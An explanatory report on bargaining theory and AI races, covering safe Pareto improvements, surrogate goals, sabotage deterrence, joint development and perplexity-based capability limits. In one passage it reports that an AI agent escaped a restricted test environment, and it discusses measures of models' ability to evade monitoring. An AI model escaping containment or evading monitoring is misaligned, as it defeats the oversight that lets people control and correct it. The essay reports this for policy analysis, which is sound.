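The parties could still disagree about which improvement to choose. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that payments between the parties make safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games, but tend to make it harder to agree on one.

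DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each side add some outcomes to its list. The added outcomes give the other side no more than it would get from its least favorite efficient deal or from the conflict itself, whichever is better for it, so it has no reason to bargain harder to get them. Under certain assumptions, each side is willing to add these outcomes, and both end up with at least as much as in their least favorite efficient deal. In the meeting example, each is guaranteed 1 instead of 0.

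The guarantee's value depends on which deals are possible. Suppose A and B can merge under only two designs, one that gives them 58 and 42 units and one that gives them 50 each. If each insisted on its favorite, they would go to war and end up with 48 and 32. The guarantee raises these amounts to at least 50 and 42. But if they can divide the 100 units in any way, each side's least favorite efficient deal gives it nothing, so the guarantee is no better than a war.

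The guarantee becomes valuable again when a conflict could be worse than losing everything. If B could impose a loss of 200 on A, failed talks would leave A with −152, but the guarantee would raise this to at least zero. It therefore protects better against extreme threats than against ordinary wars.

Each program must be able to determine exactly how the other would have responded to a different program, and neither side can wait to see the other's choice before submitting its own. Each side must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now says the published algorithm needs reworking because its unconditional fallback offer invites exploitation.

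### What the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to measure

In a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk released in April 2026, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that the AIs or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

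The Center plans to test whether current models:

- recommend commitments that would make a safe improvement impossible later
- suggest a safe improvement when one would clearly help
- understand the concept and reason correctly about other parties' incentives
- are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute
- look into such options before making a high-stakes decision

The tests will start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center also wants to see whether models do better when given material about safe improvements. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of cases and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the field has the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers.

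### What happens to the incentive to arm

Surrogate goals and simulated wars are meant to preserve each side's bargaining power, so they also preserve the reward for building it. In the earlier example where A and B can each prepare a threat for 5 units, both would still do so. Surrogate goals would only make failed talks less damaging, leaving A and B with a combined 80 units instead of 20.

If failed negotiations become less damaging, the parties may also take more risks. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. The guns model shows how much harm this could do. Suppose two sides start with 50 units each, one in ten of their negotiations will fail, and a war would destroy a fifth of what remains. They could instead agree to settle failed talks with a simulated war, which destroys nothing and gives each side the same odds as a real one.

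| What happens if talks fail | Guns each | Expected units left for each |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 22.5 | 27.0 |
| Simulated war, and both bargain as if it were real | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Simulated war, and both take its lower cost into account | 25.0 | 25.0 |

In the last row, failing to agree no longer destroys anything, so the sides divide everything in proportion to their odds of winning. This rewards arming more than splitting the surplus does, and both sides end up worse off than if they had kept the risk of a real war.

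Proponents answer that each side should take part only if the other's demands don't rise as a result. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, a side makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that its rival wouldn't take part. For example, a side that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safe improvement. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

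An AI might meet the stricter condition by adopting a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. It would then care about threats against that goal, so it would have a reason not to provoke them with inflated demands.

These conditions apply to demands, but a side could also respond to less harmful conflict by building more weapons. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's related concern that it would be a problem if people changed many other decisions because they knew their AI would later use surrogate goals. A rival may be able to check an AI's code for inflated demands, but would find it much harder to check whether a government built its arsenal because it expected conflict to be harmless. Even if both sides met the stricter condition for weapons too, they would still buy 22.5 guns each.

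Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way to avoid war while keeping failed talks just as bad for the parties. In the 100-unit example, A and B would agree never to fight and would sell an outsider the right to whatever this saved if their talks failed. In that case, A and B would take 48 and 32 units, and the outsider would get the remaining 20. An outsider who saw a 10% chance of failure would pay up to 2 units in advance, which A and B could split evenly. Each would then be 1 unit better off whether or not the talks failed, and neither would have a reason to change its demands. If no outsider were willing to buy the right, two pairs of rivals could exchange the rights to each other's savings.

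The outsider will pay more if the talks seem more likely to fail, so A and B could gain by committing to aggressive strategies before the sale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the parties make no such commitments. Rivals that had already spent years arming might not meet that condition.

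## Whether expected bargaining gives states and AI companies a reason to race

Governments and AI companies could already be arming for a settlement that nobody has proposed yet. If a government expects a few powerful states or AI systems to one day divide up the future according to each side's power at the time, it has a reason to seek more computing capacity, energy and weapons, and a lead in AI, to raise its share. Some of these take years to build, so it has a reason to start now. This holds even if it is sure there will be no war, as long as it expects a rival that would lose one to give way in the bargaining.

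The argument fails if one side takes everything, if the parties settle by a rule that ignores power, or if today's advantages no longer matter by the time they negotiate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a related doubt about the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world. A small advantage in model quality is not military domination, and Bauschard asks why people treat it as decisive when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Someone who wants a strong position in later talks might therefore do better to buy power plants than to train a slightly better model.

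### What a larger share is worth today

In the fight over 100 units, a side that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% raises its share from 50% to 58% under the split-the-surplus rule. In Forethought's example, two powers have 10 units each today and 10,000 are at stake, so the extra 8 percentage points would be worth 800 units. If there is a 5% chance that such a settlement takes place and that today's advantage still counts in it, an actor that values resources linearly would expect to gain 40 units, four times what it has now.

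A government that cares about orders of magnitude would see this differently. Going from 5,000 units to 5,800 is a 16% increase. If the government values proportional gains the same way now and later, a one-in-twenty chance of that increase is worth only about 0.7% of its present resources. Removing a one-in-twenty chance of being shut out, and ending up with 1 unit instead of 5,000, would be worth about 35% of them.

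Expected bargaining gives anyone who wants as much as possible, such as a paperclip maximizer or a person with very ambitious plans for the universe, a strong reason to race. A government with ordinary attitudes to risk should care far more about the possibility of losing everything than about the chance of better terms.

### Four motives that look alike

A state that builds data centers to get better terms in a later settlement looks much like one that builds them for other reasons, but what would satisfy a state depends on its reason for building.

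| Motive | What would satisfy it | Behavior that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Sales that cover the investment | Selling the best systems to anyone who pays enough, including rivals |
| Security | Enough strength to make an attack unprofitable | Preferring defenses, and accepting equal limits |
| Fear of a rival's dominance | Assurance that nobody can take everything | Stopping at parity |
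| Better terms later | Shares that no longer depend on power | Pressing on past parity, displaying strength, and paying to weaken the rival's fallback |

The cleanest test of whether actors build to gain bargaining power would be a binding agreement that fixed everyone's share of future resources regardless of their power. Companies would still build data centers to sell their services, and states would still want protection against anyone who might break the agreement. But an actor that had been building only to improve its share would stop. Timing could also help identify this motive, because spending to improve a bargaining position should rise before the date when shares are fixed and fall afterward.

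Much of the evidence people cite fits more than one motive. A government that bans chip sales to a rival is clearly not maximizing its companies' profits, but any of the other three motives could explain the ban.

States have bought or kept weapons with arms talks in mind. In 1970 the Nixon administration urged senators to fund the Safeguard missile defense system partly because it would strengthen the American bargaining position in arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where existing fleets were the starting point for the limits, Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu* was already complete and so exempt from scrapping. Japan kept the ship, and Britain and the United States got extra ships in return.

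### What governments and companies say

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly give reasons to race other than expected bargaining. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a race for global dominance and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This comes close to the bargaining argument, since standards are a kind of settlement that reflects relative power, but the plan doesn't present American strength as a way to get better terms from China in a later bargain.

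The companies' leaders talk mainly about security, competition and the danger of one actor dominating the rest. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, describe "commercial, national, and human" lenses on AI. They argue that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security. The stated aim in OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* is a balance of power in which no small group can dominate everyone else. A company that wanted the largest possible share would not choose that aim, though it might still announce it.

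Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for staying ahead. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also thinks a leading company can do more to pull its competitors toward safer practices, although he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

An earlier essay by Amodei, from September 2026, comes closer to the bargaining argument. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly" over the three to five years when AI matters most geopolitically. The same plan calls for coordination with China on safety. Global Times reports that he wants the American lead because a Chinese lead would be dangerous, not because it would produce better terms. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator,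 told the newspaper that the real motive was commercial.

Neither government took up Amodei's call. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry urged cooperation and warned against confrontation and cutthroat competition, while President Trump played down the need for regulation and said America was ahead. Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping for talks likely to include AI, so he may have said America was ahead partly to show strength, but he also had plenty of domestic reasons to say it.

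Some slightly older essays do appeal explicitly to bargaining position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and offer to share the benefits, until even its worst adversaries were better off taking the deal than fighting a stronger opponent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win, since China would then have to negotiate. This is almost the opposite of Forethought's advice to settle while the odds are close.

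So the idea that a lead brings better terms has influential supporters, but these statements don't show that it drives much of the spending. They are also weak evidence that it doesn't, because a state that arms to improve its terms has good reason to call its purchases defensive.

### How rivalry reduces caution

Racing uses up resources and can make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an early model of this danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between them.

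Suppose A and B both know that A is ahead by $\Delta$. If A chooses safety $s$, B can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then roughly what B can expect from winning. Letting A win is worth $(1-e)s$ to B. B therefore holds back as long as

$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s,$$

and the safest A can afford to be is $s=\Delta/e$, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, A takes so few precautions that disaster follows 90% of the time.

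Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill in developing the AI. They were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

Their race ends with a winner. If it ended in a settlement instead, the loser would get something, which would lower the enmity, $e$. Suppose the leader and the loser expect to divide the future 60–40. The loser's share is two thirds of the winner's, so $e$ falls to one third and A can maintain a safety level of 0.3. In the table, A's lead stays at 0.1 and enmity comes only from the division.

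| Division between winner and loser | Enmity | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 80–20 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 60–40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 55–45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 50–50 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Whether expected bargaining makes a race worse therefore depends on what would happen without bargaining. If the settlement reflects each team's power, the teams still have something to race for, but they have less to lose than if the winner took everything. Most of the improvement comes as the split nears equality. Moving from 100–0 to 80–20 hardly helps, while moving from 60–40 to 50–50 removes the danger completely in this model. These results assume that the loser trusts the winner to hand over the loser's share. Without that trust, the first row applies, whatever the two sides have promised.

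Later models change the choices open to the racers. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modeled how safe and unsafe strategies spread through a population of developers over many rounds. They found that when someone can win quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to come out ahead, and regulation may help. When winning takes a long time, society does better under some conditions by encouraging risk. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also lets the racers pause. Uncertainty can favor a pause in that model, which fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that ignorance sometimes helps.

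### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The rival would risk sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and possibly escalating to missile strikes on its data centers. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it stable by communicating clearly about escalation and building data centers far from cities.

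If this works, a large lead is worth less because the leader can't use it. Forethought makes the related point that when each side of a power-sharing deal keeps a way to disable the other's capabilities, either side needs a much larger lead before it would gain from breaking the deal.

But deterring large leads may not prevent small ones, and how much deterrence helps depends on how the parties will bargain later. Suppose B would sabotage any attempt by A to raise its chance of winning above 60%. Under the split-the-surplus rule, A still gains 8 units by going from 50% to 60%. Under the outside-option principle, by which fighting payoffs matter only if a side would really fight, A gains nothing until its chance passes 62.5%, so the same threat of sabotage would remove its whole incentive.

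B also has to be willing to carry it out. Suppose A is at 60% and about to reach 70%. If B does nothing, its share falls from 42 units to 34. If sabotage keeps A at 60%, B gets 42 in a later settlement, or 32 if the attack leads to war. Leaving aside the resources used in the attack, B gains by attacking as long as the chance of war is below 80%. So anyone who expects a settlement to reflect relative power has a reason to take large risks to hold a rival back, even if the rival has no plans to dominate anyone.

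If A instead advances by one percentage point, B loses only 0.8 units by waiting, and sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 8%. A could therefore advance in small steps, each too small to justify an attack.

Acquiring the means of sabotage is also a form of arming. In the 100-unit example, being able to destroy 10 more of the rival's units in a war was worth 5 more units in the bargain. Attack software and missiles aimed at data centers would improve a side's bargaining position in the same way, as would bunkers and hidden facilities that protect against them. Deterrence could therefore slow the race to build AI but also lead rivals to build these weapons and defenses faster.

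### Building the technology together

Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop advanced AI jointly. A joint project changes the incentive to race more directly than sabotage does. If every advance goes to both partners, neither can use it to get ahead, so neither has a bargaining reason to rush.

A joint project is hard to start because sharing knowledge weakens the stronger side's bargaining position. Suppose A joins with a 60% chance of winning a war and a promise of 58 units, and B then learns everything A knows through the project. If the partnership later broke up, each side would have an even chance of winning a war and would expect 40 units from it. B could demand to renegotiate, and splitting the surplus would now give A only 50. A will anticipate this, so it will want either 8 units of compensation before it shares anything or a way to make the original terms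 permanent.

The entry terms can also reward arming. If each partner's stake in the project depends on what it contributes, both will want more chips and better models before they join. Equal stakes avoid this, but like any equal split, they are easier to agree on before one side is far ahead.

Joint development covers only the assets that go into it. The partners could still compete over energy, armies and factories, and the country hosting the shared data center could seize it. They could reduce the temptation to seize it by splitting the hardware between their countries so that neither could run the system alone.

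### Limits on how capable AI may become

A limit on capability leaves the developers separate and is meant to stop them all at the same point. Interest in such a limit grew quickly in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that in September, after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already disagreed.

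On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

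Altman and Brockman argue that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

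A shared limit can remove a reason to race, but it weakens the leader's bargaining position, because the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. If A's chance of winning a war fell from 60% to 50% in the meantime, its share of a later settlement would fall from 58 units to 50. A lab or state that accepts such a limit while ahead therefore gives some evidence that bargaining position isn't its main concern. Proposing a limit is weaker evidence, because a proposal commits the lab or state to very little.

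Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on a suitable average, has a perplexity of 8. The loss that developers track in pretraining, the first stage of training, is the logarithm of this number. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

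### Why both sides have to trust the measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them:

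- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.
- Developers can move the number by changing how they set up training or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first drawback is large. The table uses oaoage's figures to compare four OpenAI models on pretraining loss and an index of overall capability.

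| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Such a limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially once a limit leaves reinforcement learning and extra inference compute as the only ways to improve.

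In the guns model, a limit with a loophole can still help both sides. Without a limit, two sides with 50 units each build 25 guns and keep 25 units, while a limit of 10 guns that both obey leaves each with 40 units. If the limit covers only ordinary guns, and either side can make an equally good unlisted kind for twice the resources, each builds 10 ordinary guns and 5 unlisted ones and keeps 30 units. If the unlisted kind took no more resources than the ordinary kind, each side would go back to 25 guns and the limit would have no effect.

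One-sided cheating leaves the side that obeys the limit worse off than an open race would. If B keeps to 10 guns and A secretly builds about 22, A ends up with 47 units and B with 22. Even if A is honest, B can't safely obey a limit unless it can tell whether A does.

The second drawback matters here because a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is, and might, for instance, test it on text in an unfamiliar format. Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. According to oaoage, each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs are improving but can't tell which is ahead. A common limit would require someone outside the labs to run the same test on each lab's real model.

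A side that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to understate its capability, but bargaining also gives it a reason to overstate it, to get a better settlement. If the same number were used for both the limit and the settlement, these incentives would partly cancel out, because a side that hid its strength would also lower its own share. But perplexity leaves out so much about capability that a lab could report a figure that makes its models look only modestly capable and still impress everyone with what they do.

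Openness puts the side that goes first at a disadvantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, though he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Among rivals who expect to bargain, such disclosures could help them agree on who is stronger, but a laggard could also learn that it is close enough to catch up.

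Anthropic's alternative is to use several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of them at once, although rivals would then have to agree on a threshold for each. Amodei favors having the checks done by evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the American industry.

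None of this yet extends to China. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't show whether a data center is staying under a limit. To verify compliance, each government would have to let people it doesn't control examine its most capable systems, and their findings would also reveal how strong its bargaining position would be in any later negotiation.
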